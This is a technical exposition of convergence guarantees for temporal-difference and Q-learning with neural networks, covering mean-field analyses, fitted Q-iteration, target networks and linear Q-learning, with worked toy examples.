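How fast training approaches $\mathcal M(\bar\nu)$ depends on a constant $\rho$ from the log-Sobolev inequality, the counterpart for distributions of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for weights. Under this inequality, a distribution far from the minimiser must move quickly. With frozen targets, the excess of $F$ over its minimum then falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\rho\tau t}$, so $\rho\tau$ is the relaxation rate.

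In TD the targets come from the current distribution, so the relevant gap is

$$G(t)=F(\nu_t,\nu_t)-F(\nu_t,\mathcal M(\nu_t)).$$

Let $v$ be the root-mean-square speed of the neurons, counting the noise as a drift from crowded regions to sparse ones. With frozen targets $G$ would fall at the rate $v^2$, and the log-Sobolev inequality gives $v^2\ge2\rho\tau G$. The movement of the targets can add at most $L_p\,W\,v$, where $W$ is now the Wasserstein distance from $\nu_t$ to $\mathcal M(\nu_t)$. The constant $L_p$ is the target sensitivity, which measures how strongly a change in the targets alters the regression problem. A small gap also implies a small distance, $W\le\sqrt{2G/(\rho\tau)}$, which is at most $v/(\rho\tau)$. Putting these together,

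$$\frac{dG}{dt}\ \le\ -v^2+\frac{L_p}{\rho\tau}\,v^2\ \le\ -2(\rho\tau-L_p)\,G,$$

where the last step requires $\rho\tau>L_p$. Under this condition the gap closes exponentially.

A closing gap shows only that the neurons keep up with their current targets, which might themselves wander forever. Settai and colleagues therefore prove that if the target distribution moves by some distance, its minimiser moves by at most $L_p/(\rho\tau)$ times that distance. Under the same condition, this makes $\mathcal M$ a contraction with a single fixed point $\nu_*$. Combining the two results gives

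$$W_2(\nu_t,\nu_*)\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{2\rho\tau\,G(0)}}{\rho\tau-L_p}\;e^{-(\rho\tau-L_p)t},$$

where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance. This is global convergence to the fixed point of the regularised problem, from any starting distribution for which $F$ is finite. Settai and colleagues describe it as the first last-iterate guarantee for TD in the mean-field regime.

### How restrictive the condition is

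One might expect that more noise is what makes $\rho\tau$ large, and the abstract does attribute the stability to "entropy-induced relaxation". The appendix points to the penalty instead. It proves a log-Sobolev inequality with

$$\rho=\frac{\lambda-D_\Delta B_2}{\tau},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho\tau=\lambda-D_\Delta B_2,$$

where $D_\Delta$ bounds the TD error and $B_2$ bounds the curvature of a neuron's output. The noise strength cancels. The explicit condition for convergence is then $\lambda>D_\Delta B_2+L_p$, which makes the penalty strong enough to outweigh both the bumps in the landscape and the movement of the targets.

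A different estimate of $\rho$ allows a weaker penalty but depends heavily on the noise. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach* (2024) uses the standard Holley–Stroock argument, whose constant shrinks exponentially as the noise falls. For neurons with outputs between $-1$ and 1, rewards up to 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the argument gives $\rho\tau\ge\lambda e^{-5.8/\tau}$. This bound is 0.3% of $\lambda$ at $\tau=1$ and effectively zero at $\tau=0.01$. The 2024 paper also shows that, for learning a single neuron, the constant at the optimum can be independent of the noise. However, Settai and colleagues need one constant that works for every pair of distributions, not only at the optimum.

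A sharper estimate cannot raise $\rho\tau$ above $\lambda$. Far from the origin, the penalty dominates the bounded neurons, so the minimiser has the tails of a Gaussian with variance $\tau/\lambda$. Any distribution with such tails has a log-Sobolev constant of at most $\lambda/\tau$. The theorem therefore always requires $\lambda>L_p$.

An environment with a single state shows how much this costs. The reward is 1 at every step and $\gamma=0.9$, so the true value is 10. If $L$ is the steepest slope of a neuron's output with respect to its weights, the target sensitivity is $L_p=0.9L^2$. When the noise is small, each neuron settles where the pull of the penalty, $\lambda\|\theta\|$, balances the pull of the data, which is at most $L$ times the Bellman error. At a learned value $V$, the Bellman error is $1-0.1V$. No neuron is then farther from the origin than $L(1-0.1V)/\lambda$, and for neurons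 that output zero at the origin this gives

$$V\le\frac{L^2(1-0.1V)}{\lambda}<\frac{1-0.1V}{0.9},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad V<1.$$

For tanh neurons, the log-Sobolev inequality gives the same bound with noise of any strength. So whenever the theorem applies, the learned value is less than a single step's reward. Scaling up the neurons' outputs doesn't help, because $L_p$ grows with the square of the scale.

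The bound of 1 is loose. Suppose each neuron outputs $20\tanh(c)\tanh(b)$, so the network could represent the value 10. Then $L_p=360$ and $D_\Delta B_2=780$, and the explicit condition requires $\lambda>1{,}140$. With $\lambda=1{,}200$ and $\tau=0.01$, all neurons collapse to the origin and the learned value is about 0.000003.

A strong enough penalty can stabilise TD on any data, which is consistent with the convergence proof not requiring on-policy data. In the two-state linear example that diverged when training updated only state 1, the weight grew at the rate $0.35w$, and a penalty with $\lambda>0.35$ would have stopped the growth.

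Settai and colleagues also ran experiments on simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix and Breakout, with 4,096 neurons and fixed policies. On Asterix, the squared TD error of unregularised training fell and then rose, and the penalty suppressed the rise. On Breakout, training was already stable and the penalty helped less. Adding noise made only a modest further difference in either game. With the experiments' settings of $\lambda=0.1$, an output scale of 100 and $\gamma=0.99$, $L_p$ is at least 9,900, about 100,000 times the largest possible $\rho\tau$. Settai and colleagues say that the experiments don't directly verify their condition, but the results do suggest that a far weaker penalty can be enough in practice.

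On-policy TD may well not need the condition. Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, study noisy flows of neurons that need not come from an energy. They require smoothness, an equilibrium with a Poincaré inequality (a weaker relative of the log-Sobolev inequality), and $\int(U_\nu-U_{\tilde\nu})\,d(\nu-\tilde\nu)\ge0$ for all pairs of distributions. The penalty cancels out of the last requirement, and on-policy TD more than satisfies it, by the inequality inherited from linear TD. A flow that meets these requirements converges exponentially from any distribution close enough to the equilibrium, and the result doesn't require comparing $\rho\tau$ with $L_p$. Convergence from distant starting points remains open in their setting.

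### The bias from noise and regularisation

The fixed point $\nu_*$ solves a regularised problem, so its values are biased. If some distribution $\nu^\pi$ represents the true value function exactly and the data are on-policy, Settai and colleagues prove that

$$\|V_{\nu_*}-V^\pi\|_\mu\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}}{1-\gamma}}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\nu^\pi$ from a Gaussian with variance $\tau/\lambda$, the distribution the neurons would have if there were nothing to learn. It measures how unusual the required weights are. If no distribution represents $V^\pi$ exactly, there is a further term, the approximation error multiplied by $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 at $\gamma=0.9$.

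With $\tau=0.01$, $\mathrm{KL}=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is $\sqrt{0.1/0.1}=1$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values can reach 10, and an error of 1 looks tolerable. But a KL of 10 is not compatible with values anywhere near 10 if the convergence theorem is also to apply. A large $\lambda$ makes the Gaussian narrow, and a network with large outputs is then very unusual. For tanh neurons with inputs of equal length, a transport inequality gives

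$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{2L^2}\,\|V^\pi\|_\mu^2\ >\ \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|V^\pi\|_\mu^2,$$

where the second step uses $\lambda>L_p=\gamma L^2$. With $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}=0.1$, the true values can have a root-mean-square size of at most 0.47, less than half the error bound. At $\gamma=0.9$ the bound always exceeds twice the size of the true values, so an estimate of zero everywhere would satisfy it.

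The bias bound doesn't require $\rho\tau>L_p$. It can still be informative about a fixed point when the penalty is weak, but the theorem then no longer shows that training from an arbitrary start reaches that point.

Zhang et al. and Settai et al. both extend their results to soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum over next actions with a smooth approximation. Settai et al. again require the relaxation rate to exceed the target sensitivity, while Zhang et al. need what they call a strong assumption about the exploration data.

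### From the idealised flow to a real network

The 2026 convergence theorem applies to a network with infinitely many neurons, trained in continuous time with exact expected updates. The only randomness is the added noise, which is independent of the data. A practical algorithm trains a finite network in discrete steps and estimates each update from sampled transitions. The theorem doesn't bound the error from any of these differences.

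Tools for closing these gaps exist for related problems. *Convergence of Mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda, 2023) handles finite width, discrete steps and stochastic gradients together, but for a fixed convex objective. *Mean Field Langevin Actor-Critic* (Yamamoto, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves linear convergence for value learning with finitely many neurons and discrete steps. Its algorithm solves a regularised inner problem before each outer update, so the result doesn't cover the plain one-step update. Li and colleagues track feature learning at finite width with one step per target, but only in environments they constructed.

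Extending the theory to more layers is difficult for a different reason. With a second hidden layer, the first layer's average passes through another nonlinear function before it reaches the output, so the value is no longer linear in the first layer's distribution. The squared loss then need not be convex in that distribution, even with frozen targets. The 2026 proof requires the frozen-target minimiser to be unique, and that uniqueness depends on convexity.

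## Freezing the target and solving each regression

The proofs for wide networks track the weights through every step of training, but only under severe restrictions on the network. Another line of work assumes that training solves the regression for each set of frozen targets, and analyzes only how errors pass from one set of targets to the next. Its theorems cover deep networks that stay far from the lazy regime, but they leave open whether SGD can solve the regressions.

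### Fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration builds this assumption into the algorithm. In round $k$ it collects $n$ transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$ and computes the targets $y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_k(s_i',a')$ from the current estimate. It then finds the best fit to those targets in a function class $\mathcal F$:

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2.$$

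For a given state and action, the targets have mean $(\mathcal TQ_k)(s,a)$. With plenty of data and a rich enough function class, each round therefore almost exactly applies the Bellman operator, which is a contraction.

DQN comes close to this when its target network stays frozen for a long time. Between target updates, it runs SGD on a single regression, and if it reaches the minimum, it has completed one round of fitted Q-iteration. Fan and colleagues study fitted Q-iteration for this reason. They also replace the replay memory with fresh, independent draws from a fixed distribution, arguing that a large memory filled by an exploring agent behaves nearly the same way.

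A one-step update changes the target long before the regression is solved, so it is a different algorithm. With a lookup table, this affects only the speed, since a small expected step toward $\mathcal TQ$ still shrinks the largest error. It matters more with a network, because the step also changes the values of other states, and those changes enter the next target uncorrected.

### The 2020 theorem on deep ReLU networks

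Fan and colleagues proved in 2020 that fitted Q-iteration with deep ReLU networks finds a nearly optimal policy. They make four assumptions about the data, the networks and the environment:

- Every round uses $n$ new, independent transitions, with states and actions drawn from a fixed distribution $\sigma$.
- The networks are sparse. Most weights are zero, none exceeds 1 in size, and the outputs stay within the range of possible values.
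- The class is nearly closed under the Bellman operator. Applying $\mathcal T$ to any network in the class gives a function built from smooth pieces, which the networks can approximate well.
- The data satisfy a concentrability condition, so no policy can concentrate on states and actions that $\sigma$ rarely produces.

Closure is easier to satisfy when the reward and the transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state. $\mathcal TQ$ then also varies smoothly with the state, even if $Q$ does not, because the operator averages $Q$ over next states.

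Concentrability is more demanding. It concerns the ratio of the distribution that a policy reaches after $m$ steps to $\sigma$. The coefficient $\kappa(m)$ is the largest root-mean-square value of this ratio under $\sigma$, over all policies, and the constant $\phi$ in the theorem bounds a weighted average of $\kappa(m)$ over all $m$. If the data cover 10,000 state-action pairs equally and some policy can steer the agent to a single one of them in $m$ steps, the ratio is 10,000 at that pair and zero elsewhere, so $\kappa(m)$ is 100. In a continuous state space, an action that always resets the agent to the same state makes $\kappa(m)$ infinite.

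Let $\pi_K$ be the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate after $K$ rounds. Then

$$\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_K}\|_{1,\mu}\ \le\ C\,\frac{\phi\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,|\mathcal A|\,(\log n)^{c}\,n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$$
$$+\ \frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{\max}.$$

The left side is the value lost by following $\pi_K$ instead of the best policy, averaged over any distribution $\mu$ for which $\phi$ is finite. Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ bounds the reward, $C$ and $c$ are constants, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for smoother problems. Convergence is global in that this loss goes to zero as $n$ and $K$ grow, from any initial estimate in the class.

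The last term is the algorithmic error, which would remain even with unlimited data. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, it is about 1.9 after $K=50$ rounds and below 0.01 after 100. With $\gamma=0.99$, it takes about 1,500 rounds to fall below 0.01.

The other term is the statistical error. This error shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ if the reward and transition density have smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, $\beta$ bounded derivatives) and the state has $d$ coordinates. For $\beta=2$ and $d=4$, cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data per round, and for $d=20$ it takes a trillion times as much. Fan and colleagues show that deep networks can avoid this growth when the problem has simpler structure. If $\mathcal TQ$ is always a sum of functions of one coordinate each, the rate is $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, and for $\beta=2$ a tenfold cut takes about 320 times as much data in any dimension.

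### How an error in one round reaches the last

Suppose round $k$ does not reproduce $\mathcal TQ_{k-1}$ exactly but misses by $e_k=Q_k-\mathcal TQ_{k-1}$. Since $Q^*=\mathcal TQ^*$ and the operator contracts the largest gap,

$$\|Q_k-Q^*\|_\infty\ \le\ \gamma\,\|Q_{k-1}-Q^*\|_\infty+\|e_k\|_\infty.$$

Applying this $K$ times gives

$$\|Q_K-Q^*\|_\infty\ \le\ \gamma^K\|Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty+\sum_{k=1}^K\gamma^{K-k}\,\|e_k\|_\infty.$$

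Each later round thus multiplies an old error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a single regression that misses by 5 contributes at most 0.61 to the error after twenty more rounds and 0.03 after fifty. Recurring errors are more serious because they can add up to as much as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if every round misses by $\varepsilon$.

This bound is attained when every round overshoots by the same amount everywhere. With $\gamma=0.99$, a constant overshoot of 0.1 leaves the values 10 too high. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) use such a shift to show that a small Bellman error can coexist with a large error in the values. They add that the shift is harmless for choosing actions because it doesn't change their ranking.

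Errors that do change the ranking cost more. If the estimates are off by at most $E$, the top-ranked action can be worse than the best one by up to $2E$. The agent may repeat this mistake at every later step, for a total loss of at most $2\gamma E/(1-\gamma)$. The initial gap $\|Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty$ is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss after $K$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max}.$$

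The second term is exactly the algorithmic error in the 2020 theorem. The first differs from Fan and colleagues' version only by the factor $\phi$. They need that factor because regression makes errors small on average over $\sigma$, not at every state, and the policy may concentrate on the states where the errors are large.

### What the global-minimum assumption leaves out

The expected squared loss of a function $f$ on frozen targets is $\|f-\mathcal TQ_k\|_\sigma^2$ plus a noise variance that doesn't depend on $f$. If training stops with a loss 0.01 above this variance, the root-mean-square error in approximating $\mathcal TQ_k$ is 0.1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\phi=1$, the propagation bound multiplies this error by 180 to give 18. This is almost uninformative, because rewards between $-1$ and 1 already limit any shortfall in value to 20. Lowering the bound to 0.18 would require every round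 to end with a loss within $10^{-6}$ of the minimum.

Fan and colleagues set this contribution to zero. They assume that each round reaches the global minimum of its non-convex training loss, saying that they "focus solely on the statistical aspect". In practice, large networks usually reach a training loss near zero on data they can fit. Fan and colleagues also cite proofs that gradient methods find the global minimum when a network has far more weights than it needs to fit the data, but those proofs don't cover the sparse networks in the theorem, which for large $n$ have far fewer nonzero weights than data points. If training fell short of the global minimum in every round, more rounds would not help.

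Their appendix proves a version with SGD, but only for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Training restarts from the same random weights in every round, projects the weights back onto a fixed ball around that starting point, and averages them at the end. For width $m$ and a number of SGD steps proportional to $m$, the regressions contribute an error of order $m^{-1/8}$, so halving that error takes 256 times as many neurons. This is again the lazy regime, where the features stay nearly fixed.

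Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization*, instead replace the non-convex regression by a convex one. On a given set of data points, a ReLU neuron matters only through which points activate it and through its weights. Fix the activation pattern, and the neuron's output is linear in its weights. If the diagonal matrix $D_j$ records the $j$-th pattern with ones and zeros, and the rows of $X$ are the inputs, the problem becomes

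$$\min_{u_1,u_2,\dots}\ \Big\|\sum_j D_jXu_j-y\Big\|^2,$$

which is convex. The neuron that got stuck at a negative weight shows what this gains. Gradient descent could not switch it on, whereas the convex problem includes the active pattern from the start. A final step splits each $u_j$ into two sets of weights that really produce the pattern $D_j$, and so turns the solution back into a network.

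The number of patterns is the obstacle, since a thousand points in general position in ten dimensions allow about $5\times10^{21}$ of them. Gaur and colleagues therefore sample patterns by drawing random neurons and recording which points activate them. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about $1/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ data samples reduce the error to $\epsilon$ plus terms that more data cannot remove, including the error from the missing patterns and the error of the best available network. Their result is closer to a complete algorithm than the 2020 theorem, but it doesn't cover SGD on the network's weights, which DQN uses.

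### How many steps to take before moving the target

If solving every regression is too much to ask, how much of each one does training have to solve? Asadi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single gradient step can be enough, provided the frozen-target problem is well behaved. Their condition compares two constants of the loss $H(\theta,w)$, where $\theta$ computes the targets and $w$ is in training:

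- $F_w$ measures the pull toward the minimum. When $w$ moves by one unit, the gradient with respect to $w$ changes by at least $F_w$ along the direction of the move, so $H$ is strongly convex in $w$.
- $F_\theta$ measures the disturbance from the target. When $\theta$ moves by one unit, the same gradient changes by at most $F_\theta$.

Moving the target by some distance therefore moves the minimum by at most $\eta=F_\theta/F_w$ times that distance. If $F_\theta<F_w$, solving each regression exactly is a contraction with factor $\eta$. If training instead takes $m$ gradient steps of size $1/L$ between copies, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes with $w$, each copy multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most $\sigma_m$, with

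$$\sigma_m^2=\eta^2+(1-\eta^2)\Big(1-\frac{F_w}{L}\Big)^m.$$

This is below 1 for every $m\ge1$. The table uses $\eta=0.9$ and $F_w/L=0.1$, and gives the counts at which the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the distance.

| Gradient steps per copy | Factor per copy | Copies needed | Gradient steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 481 | 481 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 70 | 700 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 44 | 4,400 |

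Freezing the target for longer means copying the weights less often, but it wastes gradient steps on targets that are about to change. More importantly, the condition $F_\theta<F_w$ doesn't involve $m$, so plain TD also converges wherever the theorem applies. The theorem therefore can't explain why disabling the target network made DQN worse.

The two-state example with features 1 and 2 shows what the condition measures. If a share $q$ of the updates goes to state 1, solving each regression exactly multiplies the weight by

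$$\eta=\frac{1.35\,(2-q)}{4-3q}.$$

On-policy data ($q=\tfrac12$) give a factor of 0.81 per copy. Training only on state 2 is off-policy and gives 0.675, so off-policy data can speed up convergence, as Asadi and colleagues also found in their example. Training only on state 1 gives 1.35, and the weight grows without limit. Shorter rounds don't prevent this, because with step size $\alpha$ and $m$ steps per round the factor is $1.35-0.35(1-\alpha)^m$, which exceeds 1 for every $m$.

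With more than one weight, the condition can fail in cases that are known to converge. Consider a lookup table with two states that the policy visits 90% and 10% of the time, whatever the current state. With $\gamma=0.9$, $F_w$ is 0.1 and $F_\theta$ is about 0.74, yet on-policy TD on a lookup table always converges. Networks have a more basic problem, which is that the loss isn't strongly convex. A strongly convex function has only one minimum, but even the two-weight network has several perfect solutions. Asadi and colleagues list neural networks and sampled gradients as open problems. Settai and colleagues get around the lack of convexity by working with distributions of neurons.

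### When a target network does prevent divergence

*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) gives a more positive result, guaranteeing convergence for nonlinear models on off-policy data under "mild regularity conditions" and with a well-chosen interval between copies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises this as stability for any sufficiently long interval. That can't be true without the conditions, because the two-state model trained only on state 1 diverges at every interval. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to both 2023 papers. In the linear case, the conditions require the exactly solved iteration to be a contraction already, which some off-policy distributions violate.

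Che and colleagues prove that a target network helps linear models if there are also more weights than distinct data points. A small example shows why both are needed. Two states have features $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, both lead to state 2, all rewards are zero, $\gamma=0.9$, and training updates both states equally often. The two weights can represent any pair of values, but plain TD still diverges from every nonzero start. This is because raising the estimate at state 1 raises the one at state 2 three times as much, and the target is computed from the estimate at state 2.

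If each regression is solved exactly, the shared weights no longer matter. The model fits both targets, so every round replaces both estimates by 0.9 times the old estimate at state 2, and the values shrink to zero. With a step size of 0.1, training diverges if the algorithm copies the weights every 15 steps or more often, and converges if it waits at least 16. The general formula from Che and colleagues asks for 718 steps here, so it is safe but very cautious. (Their theorem formally requires more features than states, and a third feature equal to zero in both states would satisfy it without changing anything.)

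With incomplete data, some next states never appear as starting states, and the model has to extrapolate their values from the ones it has fitted. Che and colleagues require that this extrapolation not amplify the fitted values. It is sufficient that no extrapolated value exceeds the largest fitted value in size. Complete trajectories from tasks that end satisfy the requirement, as long as the algorithm reweights the recorded next actions instead of drawing new ones that may be missing from the data. On Baird's example, where plain TD diverges even though the model has more weights than it needs, the combined method converged faster than the alternatives that follow a true gradient.

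Penalizing large weights can also restore convergence. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) combines this penalty with a target network for linear models. However, the penalty changes the solution the method converges to, and Che and colleagues cite a later result that the new solution can be less accurate than estimating zero everywhere.

Freezing the target never changes the limit that training converges to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* makes this point about an estimator for economic choice models, where target networks stabilize convergence to the projected Bellman fixed point but don't bring that point closer to the true values. A longer copy interval therefore won't help a network that has converged to poor values, which needs a better function class or better data.

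### Fitting error as a condition

*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, September 2026) specifies what a proof for SGD would have to establish. It covers algorithms that learn a value for each state and use a predictive model to choose actions, as some robot navigation systems do. The framework splits the error of each round into six parts, which come from fitting, reusing transitions, constructing targets, replay, action selection and exploration.

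Exploration causes an error that unlimited data would not remove. The target uses the state that followed the action the agent took, so it averages over exploratory actions, while the Bellman operator for the best policy takes the maximum over actions. Q-learning avoids this error because its network takes the action as an input.

Kolomeytsev assumes that every task ends within $H$ steps and that the state includes the number of steps left. The value with $h$ steps left then depends only on values with $h-1$ steps left, so each round passes an error on to states with one more step left. Only the last $H-1$ rounds affect the result. With $H=20$, a failed regression has no effect after 19 further rounds, whereas in the discounted setting its effect shrinks but never quite disappears.

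He proves that the expected loss in value goes to zero for a version of the algorithm that draws fresh samples in every round, computes action scores exactly and nearly minimises each training loss. For the version people run, with a replay memory and SGD steps interleaved with data collection, he proves only that the policy improves to optimality if all six errors, including the fitting error of SGD, shrink fast enough. Fan and colleagues had assumed six years earlier that this fitting error was zero. The theory now specifies how small it has to be and in which rounds, but there is still no proof that SGD makes it that small for a deep network of ordinary width.

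### A good network exists, but does training find it?

Several recent papers with "Bellman" or "deep Q-learning" in their titles prove theorems on a different question, how large a network must be to represent the right values. In *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*, Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025) show that a network can approximate the optimal Q-function to within $\epsilon$ with a number of weights that grows only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and the state dimension. They assume that networks of polynomial size can approximate the reward and the transitions, and that each transition stretches the distance between two states by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$, which is about 1.11 for $\gamma=0.9$.

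Some structure of this kind is unavoidable. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 lower bound for general problems with $n$ continuous state variables and $m$ continuous action variables, where the computation any algorithm needs grows at least like $(1/((1-\gamma)\epsilon))^{2n+m}$. With ten state variables and one action variable, halving the error $\epsilon$ multiplies this lower bound by about two million.

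"Solve" in the title of the 2025 paper means that a network representing $Q^*$ exists. Jentzen and colleagues build this network by hand, without training, from copies of the reward and transition networks, following a numerical scheme for fixed-point equations. Jentzen also co-authored the theorems showing that SGD and Adam can fail to reach the best loss on fixed data. The two sets of results are compatible because gradient descent may not reach the weights that represent $Q^*$.

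*Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (Qi, 2026) studies systems that move continuously under random noise, and shows that the noise makes each Bellman target smooth in the state, though only Lipschitz in the action. It uses this to derive how large a network must be to represent the targets. The required size grows as the time step shrinks, because the noise has less time to smooth the targets. The paper explicitly disclaims any convergence theorem for sampled Q-learning with exploration, replay and SGD.

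For fitted Q-iteration, theorems of this kind help to justify the closure assumption and to bound the approximation part of $e_k$, but they do not address the optimisation part. Rawat and Rust note that even when a few weights are enough to approximate the value function well, finding the best ones may in the worst case take time exponential in their number, and that SGD's randomness does not change this.

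## Learning which action is best with a neural network

Analyses of fitted Q-iteration handle the maximum over actions by assuming that training solves every regression. In plain Q-learning, the target changes after every gradient step, and the maximum then causes convergence problems even for linear models. The main theorems for neural networks avoid these problems by making strong assumptions. Two require an exploration policy that few problems allow, one requires training to start close to the solution, and the newest covers a family of environments constructed for the proof.

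### What the maximum changes

Q-learning with a lookup table converges because the Bellman operator shrinks the largest error. Chen and Maguluri derive convergence rates for such updates from a general framework. Noisy steps are hard to analyse because the largest error is not a smooth function of the estimates, so Chen and Maguluri track a smooth approximation of it that the average step still reduces.

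A linear model lacks this protection because each update changes many estimates at once. Each action's estimate is linear in the weights, but the target uses the highest estimate, so it has a kink wherever one action overtakes another. The average update still has the form $b-A(\theta)\theta$, but the matrix $A(\theta)$ now depends on the greedy policy, which takes the highest-rated action in each state. When the weights cross a kink, training starts to evaluate a different policy. If the agent also uses its estimates to choose actions, the data change too.

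The convergence proof for linear TD relies on the next state and action having the same distribution as the current ones. In Q-learning, the current action comes from the training policy and the next one from the greedy policy, so the proof's key inequality can fail.

An example with one state and two actions shows the consequences. Both actions lead back to the same state, action A gives a reward of $-0.8$, action B gives a reward of $0.2$, and $\gamma=0.9$. Always choosing B is best and yields a discounted return of 2, so the true values are $Q(B)=2$ and $Q(A)=-0.8+0.9\times2=1$. A model with one weight $\theta$ and features 1 for A and 2 for B represents both values exactly at $\theta=1$.

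If $\theta$ is positive, B has the higher estimate. An update on A then pushes $\theta$ by $0.8(\theta-1)$, and an update on B pushes it by $-0.4(\theta-1)$. If $\theta$ is negative, A has the higher estimate, and the pushes are $-0.8-0.1\theta$ for an update on A and $0.4-2.2\theta$ for an update on B.

| How the agent acts in training | Average push, $\theta>0$ | Average push, $\theta<0$ | Where $\theta$ goes |
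|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions equally often | $0.2(\theta-1)$ | $-0.2-1.15\theta$ | To $-0.17$ from below 1, to infinity from above 1 |
| Greedy 90% of the time, random otherwise | $-0.34(\theta-1)$ | $-0.74-0.205\theta$ | To 1 from a positive start, to $-3.6$ from a negative start |

With uniform training, the correct weight is an equilibrium, but nearby weights move away from it. Mostly greedy training makes the correct weight stable but adds a second stable equilibrium at $-3.6$. An agent with that weight rates A above B, so it rarely tries B. The shared weight therefore fits mainly A's losses, and it gives B an even lower estimate than A. The agent keeps losing 0.8 at most steps, although its model could represent the true values.

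### Linear models have no general theorem

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the standard sufficient condition for linear Q-learning. The agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$ that tries every action. Let $\Sigma_\pi$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the states and actions it visits, where $\phi$ is the feature vector, and let $\Sigma^*_\pi(\theta)$ be the same average with the greedy action in place of the one taken. The condition is that for some $\eta>0$ and all weights $\theta$,

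$$\Sigma_\pi\ \succeq\ 2(1+\eta)\,\gamma^2\,\Sigma^*_\pi(\theta),$$

meaning that $x^\top\Sigma_\pi x$ is at least $2(1+\eta)\gamma^2\,x^\top\Sigma^*_\pi(\theta)x$ for every $x$. With suitably shrinking steps, the weights then converge with probability 1, from any start, to the only point where the projected Bellman error is zero.

The proof follows two noiseless training paths and shows that they approach each other. The current estimates pull the paths together, and the difference between their targets can push them apart. At each next state, that difference lies between the gap in their estimates for the first path's greedy action and the gap for the second path's. The bound has to allow for both gaps, which gives the factor of 2. A correction from November 2026 includes this factor, but later papers that borrowed the condition use $\gamma^2$ without it.

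Melo and colleagues now write that their condition "will seldom be met in practice". With a lookup table, each action is greedy for some weights, so the condition requires the policy to choose *every* action with probability above $2\gamma^2$. With two actions, this requires $\gamma<0.5$, although tabular Q-learning converges for any $\gamma<1$. In the one-state example with uniform training, the condition requires $\gamma<0.56$, but the average update converges from every start up to $\gamma=0.83$.

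An alternative called SARSA replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the agent's actual next action. For a fixed policy this is on-policy TD, so the earlier inequality holds. When the policy depends on the weights, Melo and colleagues prove convergence for finitely many states if the policy always explores and changes slowly enough with the weights. They bound the disturbance from the changing policy by a multiple of the policy's rate of change, so slow enough change keeps the disturbance too small to overcome the pull toward the solution.

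This kind of convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose action A in the example gives a reward of 1 and B gives $-1$. Under a greedy policy, a positive $\theta$ makes the agent choose B, whose negative reward pushes $\theta$ down, and a negative $\theta$ makes it choose A, whose positive reward pushes $\theta$ up. So $\theta$ stays near zero while the policy keeps switching between A and B. A steep but smooth policy stops the switching, but training settles where the agent chooses A only two thirds of the time. Its average reward is then 1/3 per step, while always choosing A would give 1.

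Other results show only that the weights stay bounded. Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, cites a recent analysis in which the weights of standard linear Q-learning stay bounded in mean square but may never converge to a solution. Such a bound rules out weights that grow without limit, but there could still be several resting points, or the weights could keep moving forever.

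Mehta and Meyn study both possibilities in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*. In "optimistic" training, the agent mostly takes the actions that its current estimates favour. Here it chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with the estimates, at a sharpness $\kappa/\sqrt{1+\|\theta\|^2}$, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it explores at random. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough and $\kappa$ large enough, the weights end up within a fixed bound wherever they start, and at least one solution exists. When the weights are large, the data are nearly on-policy for the greedy policy, so by the inequality from linear TD, the updates pull the weights inward.

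Mehta and Meyn prove that training with a single weight converges to one of finitely many solutions, but with two weights they cannot rule out that it cycles forever. They construct an environment with two states, two actions and $\gamma=0.75$, in which one of the two features is the true Q-function. Even so, optimistic training has two stable solutions. In one set of ten runs from the same start, nine reached the right solution and one reached the wrong one. Calculated from their published transition probabilities, the wrong policy's cost from the first state is 6.56, compared with 2.92 for the best policy.

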